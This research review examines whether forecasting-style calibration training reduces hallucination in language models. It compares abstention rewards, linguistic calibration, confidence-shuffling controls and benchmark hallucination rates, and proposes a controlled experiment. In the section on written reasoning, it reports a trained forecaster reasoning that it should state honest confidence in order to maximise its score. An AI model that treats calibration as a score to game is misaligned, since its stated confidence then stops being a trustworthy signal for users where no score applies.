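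## Does better calibration reduce hallucination?

A better-calibrated model assigns lower probabilities to its doubtful answers, but many of those answers are still false. Hallucination falls only if a program, or the model itself, uses the probabilities to withhold or qualify doubtful answers.

### Replacing doubtful answers with "I do not know"

The simplest method is for the model to give a probability with each answer and for a program to replace the answer with "I do not know" if the probability is below a threshold. Chandak and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.1 as one way to use the improved calibration they found on SimpleQA and the other benchmarks. They don't report an error rate with this rule in place, so they haven't shown how well it reduces hallucinations.

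Its success depends on how a model spreads its confidence. Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 200 right. With a threshold of 0.1, users would see the following:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.05 on 500 questions (25 right), 0.35 on the rest (175 right) | 175 | 325 | 500 |
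| 0.2 on every question | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The model that assigns 0.9 to every answer is badly overconfident and never abstains. The model with two levels of confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the rule withholds 475 of its wrong answers and 25 of its right ones. The model that assigns 0.2 to every answer is also perfectly calibrated, but the rule doesn't help it, and raising the threshold above 0.2 would withhold every answer, right or wrong. Abstention therefore needs discrimination as well as calibration. If forecasting training only lowered all of a model's probabilities by the same formula, a developer could get the same result by raising the threshold on the untrained model.

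Calibration does make it easier to choose the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I do not know" earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so the model should answer only when p is above c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if the harm is a ninth as large as the good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but not for a patient asking about a drug. Even the model with two levels of confidence is wrong in 65% of the answers it still gives, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would give none.

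A model that assigned confidences of 0.75 and 0.95 instead of 0.05 and 0.35 could avoid the same 475 errors, because the answers would be ranked in the same order. But its developer would have to run tests to learn that the threshold should be between 0.75 and 0.95, and the right threshold might be different for another subject.

The extra point for accuracy in OpenForecaster-8B's training discouraged abstention, and the model replaced most of its "Unknown" answers with low-confidence guesses. This is useful in forecasting, where a 10% guess can be informative. But if the model does the same on factual questions, it will make more false statements unless a confidence threshold filters them out.

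### From numbers to ordinary prose

Researchers can ask a model for a probability in a benchmark, but most users ask for things like a short biography or an explanation of a disease, and the reply may contain twenty claims and no probabilities. Forecasting training scores one short answer and one probability, so it doesn't directly reward the model for writing "probably" or leaving out a doubtful date. Chandak and colleagues didn't train on long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A developer could split each reply into separate claims, ask the model how likely each one is and delete the doubtful ones, but this would add several steps to every reply.

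Models can also state one probability and act on another. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can correctly repeat that a biased coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, but don't write "heads" with 70% probability when they simulate the coin. Similarly, a model might give a claim a 30% chance when asked and still assert it in an essay.

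In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to express its uncertainty in the text it writes. They call a text calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a clinical note might give condition A a 60% chance and mention B and C as possibilities. A doctor who reads it can weigh the treatments, whereas a note that names only A could lead the doctor to choose the wrong one.

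They started with ordinary questions and answers and turned each question into a request to write a paragraph on the subject. The training of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, then had two stages:

- **Learning to express doubt.** The model wrote many paragraphs for the same request. Another language model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as unlikely. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly.
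- **Learning to express the right amount.** Llama wrote a new paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Llama couldn't game this score by choosing an answer that was sure to be wrong, because the reward always depended on the correct one.

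In both human and automated evaluations, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, which it hadn't been trained on. Since accuracy was about the same, the model had mostly learned to mark its doubtful claims rather than to avoid false ones. That still reduces hallucination if the term means presenting false statements as fact. The benefit also depends on how readers interpret the wording. Someone who takes "fairly sure" to mean 95% will be overconfident if the text was written for people who take it to mean 75%.

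Hu and colleagues, in a review of later work, report that reinforcement learning can make models express more uncertainty in long answers, but that the models still often fail to mark doubtful facts. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasting training changes how a model writes ordinary prose.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer, so that it doesn't need a separate threshold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CalibraRL* with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training questions were about facts, not future events, and each came with five Wikipedia passages.

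An earlier method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It penalises a low-confidence error as much as a high-confidence one, and gives the same reward for declining an impossible question as an easy one. CalibraRL changes both. A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −1 − 0.5c², where c is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to each word or piece of a word as it wrote the answer, not a number it states.

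The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It equals 0.5(2q − 1), where q is the estimated chance that the model would get the question right less than half the time. If the model answers in six other attempts and gets only one right, q is about 0.94 and the reward is 0.44. If it gets five right, q is about 0.06 and the reward is −0.44.

The next table gives the average share of right and wrong answers on three tests, calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report. The model declined to answer the remaining questions.

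| | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to decline if unsure | 32.9% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 53.8% | 46.1% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

Models rewarded only for right answers learned to answer almost every question. They gave the most right answers but also the most wrong ones. CalibraRL gave the fewest wrong answers. Compared with TruthRL, it lost about one right answer for every error it avoided with Llama, but with Qwen it gave slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

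Only part of this improvement comes from rewarding calibrated confidence. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with just one of the two changes. With only the confidence penalty, Llama answered 16.1% of questions wrongly and Qwen 20.2%. With only the new reward for abstaining, the rates were 15.6% and 20.4%. Either change alone therefore achieved most of the reduction, and the reward for abstaining worked about as well as the confidence penalty even though it ignored the model's confidence.

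CalibraRL also reduced the ECE on all three tests for both models, by 31% on average. But ECE was measured only on the questions the models answered, so a model could lower it by declining hard questions, without its confidence in its other answers becoming any more realistic. On Natural Questions, one of the three tests, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 26 points, from 43% to 69%, while its ECE fell by only 12.5 points, from 0.318 to 0.193. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell in four of the six comparisons. In those cases, abstaining more often may explain the better calibration, rather than the other way round.

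Much of the improvement carried over to other factual questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on TriviaQA, the easiest of the three tests, and then tested it on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −11.6 before training and −1.4 after training on TriviaQA, which means it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Training on HotpotQA itself raised the score to 5.1. Forecasting questions differ from factual ones more than these two tests differ from each other, and no published study seems to compare forecasting training with training models directly to abstain.

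### Is hallucination a kind of miscalibration?

Hu and colleagues argue that hallucination is a form of miscalibration, in which a model expresses more confidence in a claim than is justified. They extend the idea to other faults, such as stories full of clichés, needless refusals and "random" numbers that are usually 7, where they say the model's outputs or judgements don't match the distribution they should. They blame much of this on training and tests that score answers only as right or wrong, because these reward guessing. They also argue that models are often well calibrated before developers train them to be helpful and safe, and that this later training makes their calibration worse. If they are right, a calibration reward would counter one cause of hallucination.

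The argument works best if "confidence" means how sure a model sounds. In the earlier example, a model that always gives a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but if it asserts its answers without the probabilities, users still see 800 false statements. Hu and colleagues could reply that the model's prose is still miscalibrated. But then a low ECE on the probabilities a model gives when asked doesn't show that it hallucinates less in conversation.

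Hallucination can also fall without better calibration. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that giving a model relevant documents reduces hallucination but leaves its confidence unreliable. They call such remedies patches because the model still can't identify the limits of its knowledge. That may be a good reason to improve calibration as well, but it also means that factors other than miscalibration affect how often a model makes false claims.

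Hu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether their claim is causal. They describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal" but later write that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". To support the causal claim, researchers would need to improve a model's calibration without changing what it knows, then count the false claims in its ordinary replies. Hu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

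They also reject the idea that calibration will improve by itself as models become more capable. Their main evidence is a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that larger models were no better calibrated across a range of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. But that study measured how errors build up as a model generates text, not whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Developers could provide more direct evidence, but Hu and colleagues found no major model release since GPT-4 that explicitly evaluated calibration.

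### How often leading models guess

The most capable models still often give a false answer when they don't know the true one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the hallucination rate is

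incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model gets wrong or declines, not among all its answers. In the earlier example, the model with two levels of confidence gives 325 wrong answers and declines 500 questions, so its hallucination rate is 325/825, or 39%. The models that never abstain have a rate of 100%.

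In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra, so Astra doesn't lack knowledge. Two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

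Users may still prefer a model with a higher rate if it knows more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out how two models reached their results:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
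| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon has the higher net score because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds. Under that scoring, a model should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being right.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In a September version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

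## Does the transfer come from forecasting or from the scoring rule?

OpenForecaster-8B was trained on questions about the future, with a reward that depended on its stated confidence, and it got most of the questions wrong. Any of these could explain why it was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. If the reward caused the improvement, developers could train on trivia or maths problems instead, which are much easier to collect than forecasting questions that don't leak their answers. If the model only learned to state lower confidence because it was usually wrong, they could adjust its confidences with a formula and skip the training.

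### Three explanations

One possibility is that forecasting practice teaches a model to weigh incomplete and sometimes conflicting evidence, a skill it can use on other tasks. Maths problems don't give this practice because they contain everything needed to solve them. The best answer to a forecasting question is often a probability such as 30% or 60%, and a model that gets better at choosing these probabilities might also get better at judging how likely a partly recalled fact is to be correct.

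Another explanation is that any task would have the same effect if the reward scored confidence. Such a reward is higher when the model gives doubtful answers lower confidence. The signs of a doubtful answer, such as two lines of reasoning that lead to different results, may be much the same in every subject.

The transfer may just come from hard questions making a model less confident about everything. Before forecasting training, Qwen3-8B gets about a fifth of free-form forecasting questions right. If it is confident in most of its answers, it can quickly raise its reward by lowering its confidence in all of them, without learning which are wrong.

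Suppose a model states 0.9 for every answer before training and 0.5 for every answer afterwards, and its answers don't change:

| | Accuracy | Gap at 0.9 | Gap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Easier test | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | | 0.425 | 0.275 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks on any test where accuracy is below 0.7, the midpoint between the old and new confidence, and widens where accuracy is higher. Someone who looked only at the average would see a large improvement and miss that calibration got worse on the easier test.

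The explanations therefore predict different results on easy tests, on AUROC and across training materials:

| | ECE on easy tests | AUROC | Best training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting teaches a general skill | Steady or better | Rises | Forecasts |
| Any calibration reward works | Steady or better | Rises | No difference between subjects |
| Hard questions lower confidence | Worse | No real change | Only difficulty matters |

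More than one of these explanations may be partly true. An easy test can also make an overconfident model look well calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, where all the models that Damani and colleagues tested got about 90% right, a model trained on accuracy alone looked well calibrated. It stated 85–100% confidence on every test, which happened to match its accuracy on this one. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore good evidence of calibration only if the model also has a low ECE on hard tests.

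### Calibration training without forecasts

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that calibration can transfer before OpenForecaster-8B existed. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired GPT-3's own answer with a confidence equal to how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right. The model learned by imitating these confidences, without a reward.

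They then tested it on problems with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. These were easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% across problem types compared with 21% in training. The trained model's Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training problems. These results imply that even the best constant for the new test would have scored about 0.244, so the model had learned more than to give the same confidence every time. But it was still underconfident, because it had practised on harder problems. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant fitted to the training problems (0.155 against 0.153).

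Damani and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that a calibration reward is enough without forecasting questions. They trained several models with the Brier reward, mostly on questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs from Wikipedia. They removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the training questions, and one of the two from another third. The models therefore often had to answer from incomplete evidence, as a forecaster does, but none of the questions was about the future.

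The table shows the average results on tests from other subjects, before and after training. The models trained on HotpotQA took six tests of trivia, maths, science and common sense. The model trained on maths took five, including HotpotQA but no maths tests.

| Model and training questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
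| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.71 |

The last row is the most useful for comparison because Chandak and colleagues also started from Qwen3-8B. Without training on forecasting questions, the model became better calibrated and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The higher AUROCs mean that these models had learned to judge which of their answers were more likely to be right. Accuracy rose by about three points at most.

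Part of Qwen2.5-7B's gain may come from learning to use a confidence scale at all. Damani and colleagues started from a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, and its AUROC of 0.54 was barely above chance. This explanation is less likely for OLMo-2, which had already been trained to follow instructions and still improved.

The training also taught the models to write an analysis of their doubts before stating a confidence, so the reward may not deserve all the credit. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues asked a model trained only for accuracy to write the same analysis, and told the calibration-trained model to leave it out. These are the average ECEs on the six unfamiliar tests:

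| | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy alone | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The reward made much more difference than the analysis, but the choice of scoring rule made little difference. A version trained with the log score had the same ECE on unfamiliar tests, 0.21, and an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.68.

The way Damani and colleagues applied the reward did matter. In one variant, they first trained a model for accuracy, then used the calibration reward to change only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. On unfamiliar tests its ECE was 0.25, nearly as good as the main version's, but its AUROC was only 0.57. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may reinforce each other. They also think the main version may benefit from becoming more accurate during training, because it then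 has to keep revising its confidence. Both ideas would apply to forecasts, trivia and maths.

### Where the transfer weakens

*CALIBER* tests larger differences between training and test questions. Researchers at Cohere Labs trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. The reward compared the confidence stated before reasoning with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the confidence stated afterwards with whether this particular answer was right. The table gives results for the second confidence, before and after training:

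| | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Lower confidence alone could explain the 7B model's results on GPQA-Diamond, where its ECE fell by more than three quarters but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model got much better at this on TriviaQA.

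Transfer was weakest on SimpleQA. Both models got only about 5% of the questions right. If they were overconfident throughout, their average confidence after training was still about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. A model that stated 5% confidence in every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than the trained models' 0.163 and 0.214.

A likely reason is that few of the training questions called for such low confidence. After training, the models got about 80% of similar maths problems right. Forecasting questions are much harder for a small model, so training on them might transfer better to SimpleQA just because they are closer to it in difficulty. This would still benefit users with hard questions, but it wouldn't depend on the training questions being about the future.

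### How much is only a change of scale?

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models with Damani and colleagues' method and with a method of their own. In their method, the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning, and its reward is lowered when that confidence is high but the answer is wrong. They report each test separately, so a reader can estimate the models' average confidence on each one. That average equals accuracy plus ECE if the model is overconfident throughout the test, and accuracy minus ECE if it is underconfident throughout.

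The next table shows this applied to Qwen2.5-7B after it was trained on maths problems from Big-Math with Damani and colleagues' method. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% | 0.24 | 66% |
| Big-Math | 66% | 0.03 | 63–69% |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.05 | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 49% | 0.14 | 63% |
| HotpotQA | 47% | 0.15 | 62% |
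| GPQA | 40% | 0.24 | 64% |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.51 | 63% |

Accuracy ranges from 12% to 90%, but the implied confidence hardly changes. The model seems to have learned how often it was right on the training problems, about two thirds of the time, and to have stated roughly that number for everything. It looks well calibrated on TriviaQA because its accuracy there happens to be close to that number. AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 on all seven tests, so the model's confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

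Calibration training made the model underconfident on the easy questions in GSM8K, which it could nearly always solve. Its ECE there was 0.24 with Damani and colleagues' method and 0.25 with Lee and Lee's, compared with 0.10 for a copy trained only for accuracy.

To test how much the match between confidences and answers matters, Lee and Lee also shuffled their own trained model's confidences at random among its answers. Each confidence level then appears exactly as often as before, but no longer depends on the answer it is attached to. On unfamiliar tests, the average ECE was 0.50 after ordinary accuracy training, 0.19 with the shuffled confidences and 0.16 with the real ones. The Brier scores were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.26.

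A flatter spread of confidences explains about nine tenths of the improvement, so they are right to conclude that it can't explain all of it. If they shuffled only within each test, the shuffled confidences would still reflect how the model's average confidence varied between tests. The result also comes from Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROC on these tests was only 0.54. Shuffling would do more damage to a model whose confidences were more informative.

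Qwen3-8B did adapt to the difficulty of the questions. After the same training, its implied average confidence was about 57% on SimpleQA and at least 85% on GSM8K, where its ECE was 0.07, up from 0.06 before training. A more capable model can therefore avoid becoming underconfident on easy problems. But on unfamiliar tests, training mostly brought Qwen3-8B's confidence closer to its accuracy and did less to help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' method and to 0.17 with Lee and Lee's, while its average AUROC rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 and 0.69, respectively.

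This is much less than the rise from 0.59 to 0.71 that Damani and colleagues found for a model of the same name. They trained on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, while Lee and Lee trained on maths. The tests and settings also differed, so we can't tell from these two results whether the training questions caused the difference, but it seems worth checking.

### Does it matter what the questions are about?

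Lee and Lee ran a small version of that check. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the same rewards on maths and on HotpotQA. Four of their tests were unfamiliar to both copies: GPQA, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The averages over those four are:

| Reward and training questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward, maths | 0.24 | 0.54 |
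| Damani and colleagues' reward, HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Lee and Lee's reward, maths | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee's reward, HotpotQA | 0.15 | 0.54 |

For this model, training with either reward lowered the ECE by 0.3 or more, while changing the subject of the questions moved it by only about 0.03. But HotpotQA and maths questions both have settled answers, so the comparison can't rule out that training on forecasting questions would add something.

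The training that comes closest to forecasting uses scientific experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models called Ibis0 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The model reads a hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene more active in one line of cancer cells, along with up to 16 results from other experiments. It gives the probability that a further experiment, whose result it can't see, supported the hypothesis. The questions cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the genetics of human traits.

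Training on all three fields improved both calibration and discrimination. In the version that states a probability without written reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.773, and calibration error, on a measure similar to ECE, fell from 0.310 to 0.032. The training raised the model's probabilities because the untrained model had assigned true hypotheses probabilities that were too low. A calibration reward moves a model's probabilities towards the success rate in the training data, so it lowers confidence only when the untrained model's confidence is above that rate, as it usually is.

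To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two fields and tested it on the third. They split the improvement into the parts due to calibration and discrimination, then compared each with the improvement from training on all three fields.

| Field left out | Brier score, untrained → trained on the other two | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs | 0.363 → 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
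| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 → 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Human genetics | 0.351 → 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

The model kept much of its improvement in calibration when tested in a new field, but almost none of its improved ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three fields, its Brier score was still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The transfer of calibration may also come partly from the design of the test. As Igoe and colleagues point out, exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true, so a model that learned to centre its probabilities on 50% in two fields would be right to do the same in the third.

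This is a warning for forecasting training, because the task is so similar, but it isn't decisive. Igoe and colleagues tested transfer only on a version in which a small added layer produces the probability directly. The versions they trained with a reward, as OpenForecaster-8B was, might have transferred more. Ranking hypotheses in an unfamiliar branch of biology is also harder than noticing a slip in one's own reasoning, because it requires knowledge that the training never supplied.

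Igoe and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, a correction formula with two adjustable numbers, to the untrained model. They fitted it on half the questions in each field and used it on the other half. This lowered the Brier score from 0.334 to 0.232, while training lowered it to 0.193. Platt scaling therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement from training, and the rest required better discrimination. Rescaling also needs known outcomes from the same field, which a developer may not have without knowing what users will ask.

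Language models may be able to learn about probabilities without training on real events. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw one random number from a mathematical distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. Language models do this badly and tend to repeat the same few numbers. After training on 24 kinds of distribution, the models' typical error on 12 other kinds fell by a factor of two to four. They also gave more varied answers to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

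Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration, which concerns how often a model produces each output, from how sure a model is that an answer is right. The models had learned to act on a probability given in the prompt, like the biased coin in Hu and colleagues' example, whereas forecasters have to work the probability out. It would be easy to ask the same models for their confidence in factual answers before and after training. If that confidence became clearly better calibrated, it would count against the idea that a model needs practice on real uncertain events.

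These experiments suggest that OpenForecaster-8B's gains most likely came from a calibration reward, and that lower confidence was a substantial part of the effect. They don't show that forecasting questions are better for training than other questions, but they weren't designed to test that. However, what a model learns from such a reward can apparently depend on the kind of question it practises on, since free-form practice didn't improve yes/no forecasts in Chandak and colleagues' comparison of formats.

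### The missing experiment

None of the studies above trains one copy of a model on forecasts and another on ordinary questions while keeping everything else the same. Doing so would separate the three explanations. Qwen3-8B would be a good model to start from, because results already exist for it with both kinds of training. Researchers would make four versions:

- a copy trained on free-form forecasting questions, with excerpts from earlier news
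- a copy trained on ordinary factual questions, with excerpts from reference works
- a copy trained on equal numbers of each
- an untrained copy whose stated confidences they correct with Platt scaling

The three trained copies would need the same reward, number of questions, number of attempts per question and limit on reasoning length. Chandak and colleagues' final reward gives an extra point for a right answer but Damani and colleagues' doesn't, so comparing their published models would mix the effect of the questions with the effect of the reward.

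Difficulty is the most important thing to match. If Qwen3-8B gets 20% of the forecasts right and 60% of the ordinary questions, the copy trained on forecasts will probably end up less confident, and that alone will make it look better on SimpleQA and worse on GSM8K. Researchers could choose ordinary questions that the untrained model also gets right about 20% of the time, and make some of them hard in the way forecasts are by removing the passage that contains the answer, as Damani and colleagues did. They could also train another copy on forecasts that the model usually gets right. If that copy also became underconfident on easy tests, low accuracy in training couldn't be the reason.

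The rescaled copy needs two versions of its correction. One would use a curve fitted to the forecasting questions. This is the fair comparison, because the trained copies don't see answers from the final tests either. The other would use a curve fitted to half of each test and applied to the other half, as Igoe and colleagues did. This would show the most that rescaling could achieve with ideal data.

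The tests should range from easy to very hard, such as GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA. Researchers would report accuracy, ECE and AUROC separately for each test, since an average can hide a loss on the easy ones. They would also report whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show.

GPQA-Diamond is too small to detect modest differences in discrimination. If a model gets 60% of the 198 questions right, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.04. The standard error is about 0.005 on MMLU-Pro at the same accuracy, and about 0.015 on SimpleQA at 10% accuracy. A 0.03 difference between two copies would therefore be clear on MMLU-Pro, borderline on SimpleQA and undetectable on GPQA-Diamond.

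If, on tests that resemble neither kind of training question, the copy trained on forecasts had a higher AUROC than the one trained on ordinary questions, that would be good evidence that forecasting teaches something general. Equal gains in both would suggest that the reward caused them. If neither had a higher AUROC than the untrained model, and the curve fitted to forecasts lowered the ECE as much as the training did, the training had only rescaled the model's confidence. The mixed copy would show whether a developer should add forecasts to other training or use them instead of it.

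Training each copy three times, to allow for luck, would take about 9,000 chip-hours if each run took 1,000, as OpenForecaster-8B did. Researchers could start with a test that requires no training, by giving GSM8K to OpenForecaster-8B and to the original Qwen3-8B, which gets about 90% of it right and is already well calibrated there. If forecasting training mainly lowers confidence, OpenForecaster-8B should be clearly underconfident on these problems.

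## Do trained forecasters reason better, or only state better probabilities?

A model can improve its forecasting score without reasoning better. For example, its Brier score improves if it makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Better reasoning should also make a model's probabilities more consistent with each other and improve how it uses evidence, and researchers can test both.

### Do the probabilities add up?

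Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass by 2028 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, so we know before 2028 that at least one is wrong. Paleka and colleagues designed ten checks of this kind. For example, rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, and "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. Chandak and colleagues note that models that do well on these checks also tend to be better forecasters.

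The checks come with two measures of inconsistency. The arbitrage measure is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. It grows roughly with the square of the error, so it is about 0.01 if the model's two probabilities for the law sum to 110% and about 0.04 if they sum to 120%. The frequentist measure compares the inconsistency with the random variation expected from a consistent but noisy forecaster, and it grows roughly in proportion to the error.

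Chandak and colleagues ran the checks on Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training, using questions about events up to 2028 and no news articles. In an earlier version of their paper, inconsistency fell by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one. In the table of a later version, it fell by only 15% and 4%, though the main text still gives the earlier figures. Because the arbitrage measure squares the errors, a 15% fall means the typical error shrank by only about 8%.

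The newer table also shows a large improvement on "A and B" questions but a 46% worsening on negation, the simplest check of all. Lower probabilities could explain both changes. The table shows how two forecasters who ignore the questions would do on three of the checks:

| Check | Always answers 50% | Always answers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" sum to 100% | passes | fails (40%) |
| "A and B" is no more likely than A or B | passes | passes |
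| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | fails (25% against 50%) | fails (4% against 20%) |

A model that learns to give lower probabilities to everything tends to do worse on negation, because it lowers its estimates for both the event and its opposite. It can still do better on "A and B", since its answers vary less. OpenForecaster-8B may have learned this from its 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, if most of them resolved to "no". In Dai and colleagues' set of Metaculus and Polymarket questions, 83% resolved to "no". Researchers could test this by checking whether the trained model's probabilities for an event and its opposite usually sum to less than 100%.

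The checks are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, because a model's probabilities could be perfectly consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

### How the written reasoning changes

Chandak and colleagues also published the model's summaries of its own reasoning at three points in training. On the question about Harvard's records, the untrained model wrote that its articles described a 72-hour deadline, not a week, set by Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, but still gave her as its answer. After 800 training steps, it wrote that the question's background referred to the Secretary of State, and it switched to the right answer, Marco Rubio. This is better use of the evidence, although the model also wrongly wrote that Rubio had held the post in 2024. He took office in January 2025.

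In another example, the model's answer got worse with more training. Asked which Australian state besides New South Wales would be affected by a second surge of rain and wind, it correctly answered "Victoria" before training and after 400 steps, but "Queensland" after 800, although its articles mentioned both states. At 400 steps, it also wrote that it should be honest about its confidence to maximise its score. The model can thus treat calibration as a way to score well, and calibration learned for that purpose may not carry over to tasks without a score.

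A cautious probability can also hide bad reasoning. One test question asked when New York City's election board would certify the result of the Democratic mayoral primary of 24 June 2025. OpenForecaster-8B wrote that certification usually takes two to six weeks, which would put it between 8 July and 5 August. It then answered 15 August, outside its own range, with a confidence of 20%. The correct date was 15 July. Because the model's confidence was low, the mistake reduced its Brier reward by only 0.04.

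These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how often training improves the reasoning. A July 2026 study by Sarfati and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting developer Eternis, provides more systematic evidence. They examined two trained forecasters, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and compared the models' words with their internal activations.

### Does the model know more than it states?

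The 8B forecaster is Qwen3-8B trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its answers were right. Sarfati and colleagues then made the model choose its words more randomly and had it attempt each question ten times. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at the least random setting to 30% at the most random. Over most of that range, the model's average confidence hardly changed, so it didn't reflect how unstable the answers had become.

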